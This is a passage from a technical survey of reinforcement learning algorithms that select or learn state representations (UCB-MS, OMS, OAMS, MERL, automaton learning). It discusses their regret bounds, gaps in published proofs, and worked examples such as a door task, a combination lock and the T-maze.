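If all candidates have S states, the bound becomes D̄S√(|Φ|AT), which is UCRL2's bound multiplied by √|Φ|. For the coin-flip task with "last observation" and "last two observations" as candidates, D̄ = 6 and δ = 0.05, the bound with the proof's constants falls below T after about 85 million steps. UCRL2's bound with the right representation takes 77.5 million steps, and the bounds for BLB and IBLB take more than 10^16. The agent learns much sooner than the bound guarantees. After a few thousand steps, the optimistic reward of "last observation" drops towards 0.5, and the agent switches to the right representation without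 having to eliminate the wrong one.

### When the diameter is unknown

For an agent that knows no upper limit on D, Ortner and colleagues suggested starting with D̄ = 1. Whenever the agent has eliminated every candidate, it doubles D̄ and restores them all. Six doublings are enough for D = 40. According to their Theorem 6, this adds almost nothing to the regret, which is at most of order D√((S_max S_Σ A + |Φ| log D)T), up to logarithms.

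This proof also has a gap, because it reuses the argument for Theorem 4, which works only while φ° is on the list. While D̄ is too small, the agent may eliminate φ° and keep a worse candidate that passes every test. The agent then never runs out of candidates, so it never doubles D̄.

Consider a task with a door and two actions, pushing and waiting. Pushing a closed door gives no reward and opens it with a probability of one in ten million. Pushing an open door gives a reward of 1 and leaves it open. Waiting always gives a reward of 0.5 and closes the door. The right representation has two states, "open" and "closed", with a diameter of ten million and a best average reward of 1. The other candidate has a single state, which doesn't distinguish an open door from a closed one.

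With D̄ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the agent first uses the right representation. The agent's optimistic estimate of the reward per step stays at 1 because the door might open at any moment, but it earns at most 0.5. It eliminates this candidate within about 100,000 steps, almost certainly before the door has opened. Under the other candidate, the agent expects 0.5 from waiting and gets it, so this candidate always passes the test. The agent keeps losing half a reward per step, and for large enough T the total loss exceeds the bound in Theorem 6.

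Theorem 4 is unaffected, and it still gives regret that grows with √T for an agent that does not know the diameter. The agent can restart UCB-MS in stages of doubling length and set D̄ = i in stage i, much as BLB raises its guess. Theorem 4 applies from stage D onwards, and the earlier stages add less than 2^D to the regret. But this brings back the term exponential in the diameter that OMS and UCB-MS were meant to remove.

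The table gives the bounds up to constants and logarithmic factors, for candidates with at most B states each. The BLB bound uses the logarithmic guess at the diameter.

| Algorithm | Knowledge of the diameter | Regret bound | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLB (2011) | none | B√(A\|Φ\|) T^(2/3) + DB√(AT) + 2^D | proved |
| OMS (2013) | none | D A B^(3/2) √(\|Φ\|T) | proof invalid |
| UCB-MS (2019) | upper limit D̄ | D̄ B √(A\|Φ\|T) | proved |
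| UCB-MS with doubling (2019) | none | D √((AB² + log D)\|Φ\|T) | fails in the door task |

### Overlapping representations

The total S_Σ counts the states of different candidates as if they were unrelated. Ortner and colleagues replaced it with an *effective* number of states, S_Φ, which is the number of states needed so that visiting them also brings about visits to all the others. If every candidate merges states of one finest representation, S_Φ is the size of that representation. S_Σ can be exponentially larger, because every subset of that representation's states could be a state in some coarser candidate.

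The replacement works because visits to a merged state can double only if visits to at least one of its fine states have at least doubled. The fine states alone therefore limit the number of episodes that end with a doubling. Up to |Φ| more episodes may end with an elimination. The published theorem omits these episodes, which is justified if |Φ| is no larger than S_Φ. Otherwise the regret bound needs another term of order D̄√(|Φ|T).

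In the coin-flip task, suppose the candidates are "last k observations" for k from 1 to 10. The finest has 1,024 states and all ten together have 2,046, so the refinement improves the bound only by a factor of about √2. The finest representation is also Markov, so the agent could run UCRL2 with it. UCB-MS has the better guarantee because of the diameter, which is 2,046 for the last ten observations and 6 for the last two. The number of states in its bound is still 1,024, although four are enough to act optimally.

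Ortner and colleagues proposed reducing this dependence by having the agent also guess the number of states. As before, the agent doubles its guess after eliminating every candidate. The proofs have the same gap as the proof of Theorem 6, because the agent can eliminate the right representation when its guess is too small.

### How regret depends on the number of candidates

The proved UCB-MS regret bound grows with √|Φ| when the candidates have equally many states and no known overlap, so a hundred times as many candidates make the bound ten times larger. Maillard and colleagues conjectured in 2013 that √|Φ| is optimal, but thought log|Φ| plausible if the agent could use what it learns with one representation to judge the others. Ortner and colleagues knew of no lower bound on how regret depends on |Φ|. Two of the four reviewers whose reports NeurIPS (2019) published with their paper had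 asked about lower bounds.

A combination lock example shows that a log|Φ| dependence is impossible in general. The agent enters 20 binary digits, one per step, then starts again. Each attempt gives a reward of 1 with probability one half, or with slightly higher probability if the digits match a secret code. For each of the 2^20 possible codes, there is a candidate that tracks the position and whether the digits so far match that code. Each candidate has 39 states, and the one for the secret code is Markov with a diameter of 38.

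Each attempt provides information only about the code entered, so the task is a bandit problem with |Φ| machines and T/20 pulls. In the worst case, every method has regret of order √(|Φ|T/20) once there are at least as many attempts as codes. For longer codes, the number of states and the diameter grow only like log|Φ|, so they cannot account for the factor √|Φ|. The UCB-MS bound therefore has the best possible dependence on |Φ|, up to logarithmic factors, unless the candidates have structure that the agent can exploit.

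More recent work without resets does not improve on it. Masoumian and Wright (2024), in *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization*, proved a bound that grows with √T but also linearly with the number of candidates. Their method also requires an upper limit on the span, and the candidates must be ordered by complexity, with every candidate after the first adequate one also adequate.

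Logarithmic dependence is possible in settings with more structure. *Provably Efficient Representation Selection in Low-rank Markov Decision Processes* (2021) gives a bound with a factor of log|Φ| for tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps and whose transition probabilities have a simple algebraic form. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, derive a bound in which |Φ| appears only as ln|Φ| under a square root. Their tasks also restart, and each candidate is a way of grouping the states that the agent observes. One grouping must be exactly right, and what the agent observes next may depend on the past only through the group it moves to. The combination lock violates this second condition because the observed state would have to be the full sequence of digits entered so far, and the next sequence always contains the previous one.

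## 2014 to 2026: when no candidate is exactly right, and later approaches

BLB, IBLB, OMS and UCB-MS all assume that at least one candidate is exactly Markov. A designer who divides a robot's position into cells can rarely guarantee this, because where the robot goes next usually depends on where it is within the cell. In 2014, Ortner and colleagues dropped this assumption. They still assume that a true Markov representation φ° with finitely many states exists, and they still measure regret against the best average reward ρ* achievable in φ°, but φ° need not be among the candidates. Their algorithm, OAMS (Optimal Approximate Model Selection), has to work with approximations of φ°.

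### Measuring the error of a candidate

Under φ°, r(s, a) is the mean reward and p(·|s, a) gives the transition probabilities. A candidate φ is an *ε-approximation* of φ° if it meets two conditions.

1. It merges only histories that are nearly alike. If φ assigns h and h′ to the same state, then for every action a
 |r(φ°(h), a) − r(φ°(h′), a)| < ε and ‖p(·|φ°(h), a) − p(·|φ°(h′), a)‖₁ < ε/2,
 where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences over all next states.
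2. Its states correspond to groups of true states. For each state u of φ, compare the probability that φ moves to u with the probability that φ° moves into the group for u. These differences add up to less than ε/2.

The second condition holds automatically if φ simply merges states of φ°.

In the coin-flip task, "last observation" merges 00 with 10. Action 0 earns 1 in the first state and nothing in the second, so ε has to exceed 1 and the approximation is useless. If repeating the last flip instead earned 0.80 when the last two flips agree and 0.82 when they differ, and the other action earned nothing, "last observation" would be an ε-approximation for any ε above 0.02. It would also lose no reward, because repeating the last flip would always be best. ε therefore gives only an upper limit on the loss.

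### How much reward an approximation can lose

Let M be the true MDP, with diameter D, and let M̄ be an MDP on the merged states whose rewards and transition probabilities are within ε of those of M. Theorem 1 of the 2014 paper states that their best average rewards differ by at most ε(D + 1). The errors in the rewards contribute at most ε per step. An error in the transition probabilities can send the agent to a worse state, which costs at most D, and this contributes εD. (A total difference of ε moves only ε/2 of the probability from some states to others, so the same argument gives the slightly better bound ε(D/2 + 1).)

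Theorem 2 shows that the dependence on D is unavoidable. For every ε and every D between 2 and 4/ε, there are MDPs M and M̄ whose best average rewards differ by more than εD/56. The example has three states, and only s₁ gives a reward (1 per step). From s₁ the agent can try to move to s₀ or s₀′, and either attempt succeeds with probability 2/D per step. The probability of returning to s₁ is 2/D per step from s₀′ and slightly higher, 2/D + ε/2, from s₀. Getting from s₀′ to s₀ takes D steps on average, D/2 to reach s₁ and another D/2 to reach s₀.

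Take D = 20 and ε = 0.01, so the two return probabilities are 0.1 and 0.105. An agent that always heads for s₀ spends 0.105/0.205 of its time in s₁ and earns about 0.512 per step. A representation that merges s₀ with s₀′ hides the difference between them. The two moves then look equally good, and an agent that always heads for s₀′ earns 0.5. It loses about 0.012 per step, which lies between the lower bound of 0.0036 and the upper bound of 0.21. (The published calculation gives a difference of only 0.006, which matches an agent that heads for s₀ and s₀′ equally often.)

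After a million steps, the agent with the merged states has lost about 12,200 rewards, and it keeps losing them at the same rate. More data cannot help, because the representation discards information the agent needs. In the worst case, an agent restricted to approximate candidates therefore has regret that grows in proportion to T.

### How OAMS guesses the errors

OMS would not work on a list with no Markov representation, because it compares each candidate's rewards with what a Markov representation would earn and so could reject every candidate. OAMS keeps the episodes, runs and penalties of OMS, but adds a guess ε̃(φ) of each candidate's unknown error. All guesses start at ε₀, a precision that the designer chooses.

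OAMS widens the confidence intervals for rewards and transition probabilities by the guess, ε̃(φ). It also raises the candidate's penalty by ε̃(φ)(span + 3), where the span is the value span of the optimistic MDP. The reward test then lets the candidate fall short of its optimistic reward by the same extra amount per step. If the candidate still fails, OAMS keeps it on the list, doubles the guess and starts a new episode.

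With ε₀ = 0.01 and a true error of 0.05, the guess can double from 0.01 to 0.02, 0.04 and then 0.08. It then stops with high probability, because a candidate passes every test once its guess is at least as large as its true error. The guess therefore stays within twice the true error, unless it started higher. It may remain below the true error if the candidate collects enough reward to pass the tests.

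Theorem 3 states that, up to constants and logarithms and apart from a term that grows only logarithmically with T, the regret is at most

D · max{ε₀, ε(φ)} · T + (D S_φ A √S_Σ + √|Φ|) √T.

Here ε(φ) is the error of φ, S_φ its number of states and S_Σ the total number of states over all candidates. The bound holds for every approximation φ on the list, so the candidate with the best compromise between size and precision determines the guarantee. A coarse candidate gives the better bound for small T, and a finer one for large T. Choosing ε₀ = 1/√T keeps the designer's imprecision from adding a term linear in T, but it adds a logarithmic factor and requires knowing T in advance.

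### Whether the bound survives the error in the OMS proof

The proof of Theorem 3 repeats the faulty step from the OMS paper. Even when a run stops after ℓ steps, the proof uses the run's maximum length, 2^j. This is valid only if the chosen candidate's estimated reward is at most ρ*, but an optimistic algorithm often chooses candidates with higher estimates.

As in OMS, the problem comes from the part of the allowance that grows like √ℓ, which does not cancel. The new terms with ε̃ do cancel no matter when the run stops, because they grow in proportion to the number of steps in both the penalty and the test. Since Theorem 3 bounds the total regret, neither its √T part nor its linear part has a valid proof.

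Ortner and colleagues acknowledged the problem in their 2019 discussion of UCB-MS. Theorems 1 and 2 do not depend on the faulty step, because they compare two MDPs and involve no learning algorithm.

The 2014 paper also gives a bound for OMS whose state-dependent factor involves only the states of φ°, but this result has a further problem. Its proof bounds the chosen candidate's penalty by pen(φ°) − 1, which is impossible when OMS chooses φ° itself. The selection rule gives a bound of pen(φ°) + 1 instead, and with that bound the argument no longer limits the size of the chosen candidates independently of T.

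In 2019 Ortner and colleagues thought that UCB-MS could be adapted to approximate candidates, but they left the details open. The adaptation is short if the agent knows an upper limit D̄ on the diameter. It widens the confidence intervals as OAMS does and picks the candidate with the highest ρ⁺(φ) − ε̃(φ)(D̄ + 3). It doubles the guess ε̃(φ) when the candidate falls short by more than Γ + ℓε̃(φ)(D̄ + 3), where Γ is the allowance of UCB-MS. The two additions cancel at any ℓ. For every approximation φ on the list, the regret of an episode is then at most

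Γ + 1 + ℓ[(D + 1)ε(φ) + (D̄ + 3) max{ε₀, 2ε(φ)}],

plus a small planning error. Summing over episodes as for UCB-MS gives a linear part of order D̄ · max{ε₀, ε(φ)} · T and a remainder of order √T.

### Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag: arbitrary environments

Another line of work allows any dependence on the past but requires each candidate to specify all its probabilities. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) gave the agent N such environments, one of them true, in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*. Ryabko and Hutter had proved convergence in the limit for such lists if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Lattimore and colleagues did not need this condition because they discounted future rewards. A reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one, so only about the next 1/(1 − γ) steps matter.

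They also replaced regret with *sample complexity*, the number of steps at which the value of the agent's policy is more than ε below that of the best policy, both measured from the current history. An agent that has permanently reduced the reward it can get is therefore compared only with the best it can still do.

Their algorithm, MERL, finds the policy and the two remaining environments for which the predicted discounted rewards differ most. If the difference is more than ε/4, the agent follows that policy for a fixed number of steps and compares the rewards with both predictions. At least one prediction must be wrong by more than ε/8 on average, and MERL drops an environment once its errors add up to more than chance would explain. If the difference is ε/4 or less, the agent follows the best policy for any one of the remaining environments. Like BLB, MERL tests rewards. It cannot estimate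 transition probabilities from frequencies, because no history occurs twice.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample complexity is at most of order

N / (ε²(1 − γ)³) · log²(N / (δε(1 − γ))),

and a lower bound matches this up to logarithmic factors. For certain infinite classes, the number of environments needed to approximate the whole class to within ε takes the place of N.

A state representation with unknown probabilities corresponds to such an infinite class. In the coin-flip task with four states and two actions, a grid with steps of 0.1 for every probability and mean reward contains about 10^28 MDPs. UCRL2 avoids this problem because it estimates each state-action pair on its own instead of treating every combination of values as a separate hypothesis.

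### Selecting among nested families

Later work on model selection mostly assumes that the agent observes the state and is uncertain only about how complicated the transition probabilities are. In *Model Selection for Generic Reinforcement Learning*, Ghosh, Chowdhury and Ramachandran (2021) consider M families of possible transition rules, each containing the one before. They assume that the true rule belongs to at least one family, the agent knows the reward function, and the task restarts every H steps.

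Their algorithm works in epochs of doubling length. At the start of each one it fits every family to the past data, by predicting the value of the next state, and selects the smallest family whose average squared error is below a threshold. It then runs an optimistic algorithm with that family. The regret is at most of order

dH² + √(d m H² T)

up to logarithms. Here m measures the size of the smallest correct family (the logarithm of the number of rules needed to approximate it), and d measures how slowly observations narrow it down. The optimistic algorithm would have regret of the same order if it knew the right family from the start, and selection adds only a term that grows like log T.

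This is the kind of statistical test that BLB was designed to avoid, and it relies on an assumption called *separability*. Every rule in a family that is too small must mispredict the expected value of the next state by at least a fixed margin, at every state and action. A family that is wrong about only one state violates this assumption.

In *Model Selection in Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximations*, Ghosh and Chowdhury (2022) extended the approach to bandits under a weaker separability assumption, which concerns only actions with similar rewards. They acknowledged that when the reward function is smooth, even this assumption is so strong that almost any method could find the right class.

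Without separability, the known regret bounds for selection are larger. Masoumian and Wright cite a result for tasks that restart, with a regret bound M times that of the simplest adequate class. Their own result, like Kandemir and Çelikok's 2026 bound, holds only if the list includes a correct candidate.

### Learning the representation as an automaton

In 2014 Ortner and colleagues wrote that the most challenging goal was to generate suitable representations by algorithm instead of assuming a list of them. Researchers studying *regular decision processes* pursue this goal for one class of environments. In such an environment, a finite automaton reads the actions and observations one at a time, and its current state determines the probabilities of the next observation and reward. The automaton is thus a Markov representation, which the agent has to learn.

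The T-maze is a standard example. At the start of a corridor, the agent sees a signal that shows whether the goal lies above or below the junction at the far end. All corridor cells look alike, and the agent may linger in them, so no fixed number of recent observations is sure to include the signal. An automaton needs only two copies of the maze, one for each signal.

Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes*, explain that selecting from a list is impractical here because the number of candidates is exponential in the number of states. With four states, two actions and two observations, there are 4^16 possible transition tables, or about 4.3 billion. The UCB-MS bound grows only with the square root of this number, which is still 65,536. Deb and colleagues add that algorithms in Hutter's tradition, which build states from the most recent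 part of the history, cannot reach the best reward in this setting.

Their method builds the automaton from a fixed record of episodes.

1. For each state found so far, it considers every action and observation that could follow, and treats each result as a possible new state.
2. It compares what happened in the rest of the episode after this possible state with what happened after each existing one.
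3. If the difference from every existing state exceeds a threshold, it adds the new state. Otherwise it merges the new state with one that it resembles.

The threshold shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the smaller number of episodes in the comparison. Telling apart two states whose futures differ by μ therefore takes at least about 1/μ² episodes through each state. (The paper's theorem has 1/μ, which is too few for this test.) The number of episodes needed thus depends heavily on how the difference is measured. Earlier methods used the largest difference in the probability of any single sequence of future events. In the middle of a T-maze corridor of length 10, that difference is only 0.5^6, or about 0.016, so the test needs about 4,000 episodes. The difference shrinks exponentially as the corridor gets longer.

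Deb and colleagues instead compared the probabilities of simple patterns, such as the upper signal appearing at some later point. In long episodes, an agent moving at random will almost certainly return to the start and see the signal again, so this probability is close to 1 in one state and 0 in the other.

In experiments on five small tasks, the method with simple patterns found an 18-state automaton for the T-maze, and the resulting policy earned an average reward of 4. FlexFringe, an established program for learning automata, found a 29-state automaton, and its policy earned nothing. In the largest task, a small building with corridors, the new method earned an average reward of 0.91 and FlexFringe earned 0.33, but the new method's automaton had 5,134 states, compared with 897 for FlexFringe.

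These results do not bound regret, because the agent learns from existing data instead of exploring. The data must include every situation that the best policy would reach, and the number of episodes needed grows as the rarest relevant situation becomes rarer. Earlier algorithms for regular decision processes do learn while acting, some with bounds on the number of samples, and Deb and colleagues plan to extend their method to learn this way too.
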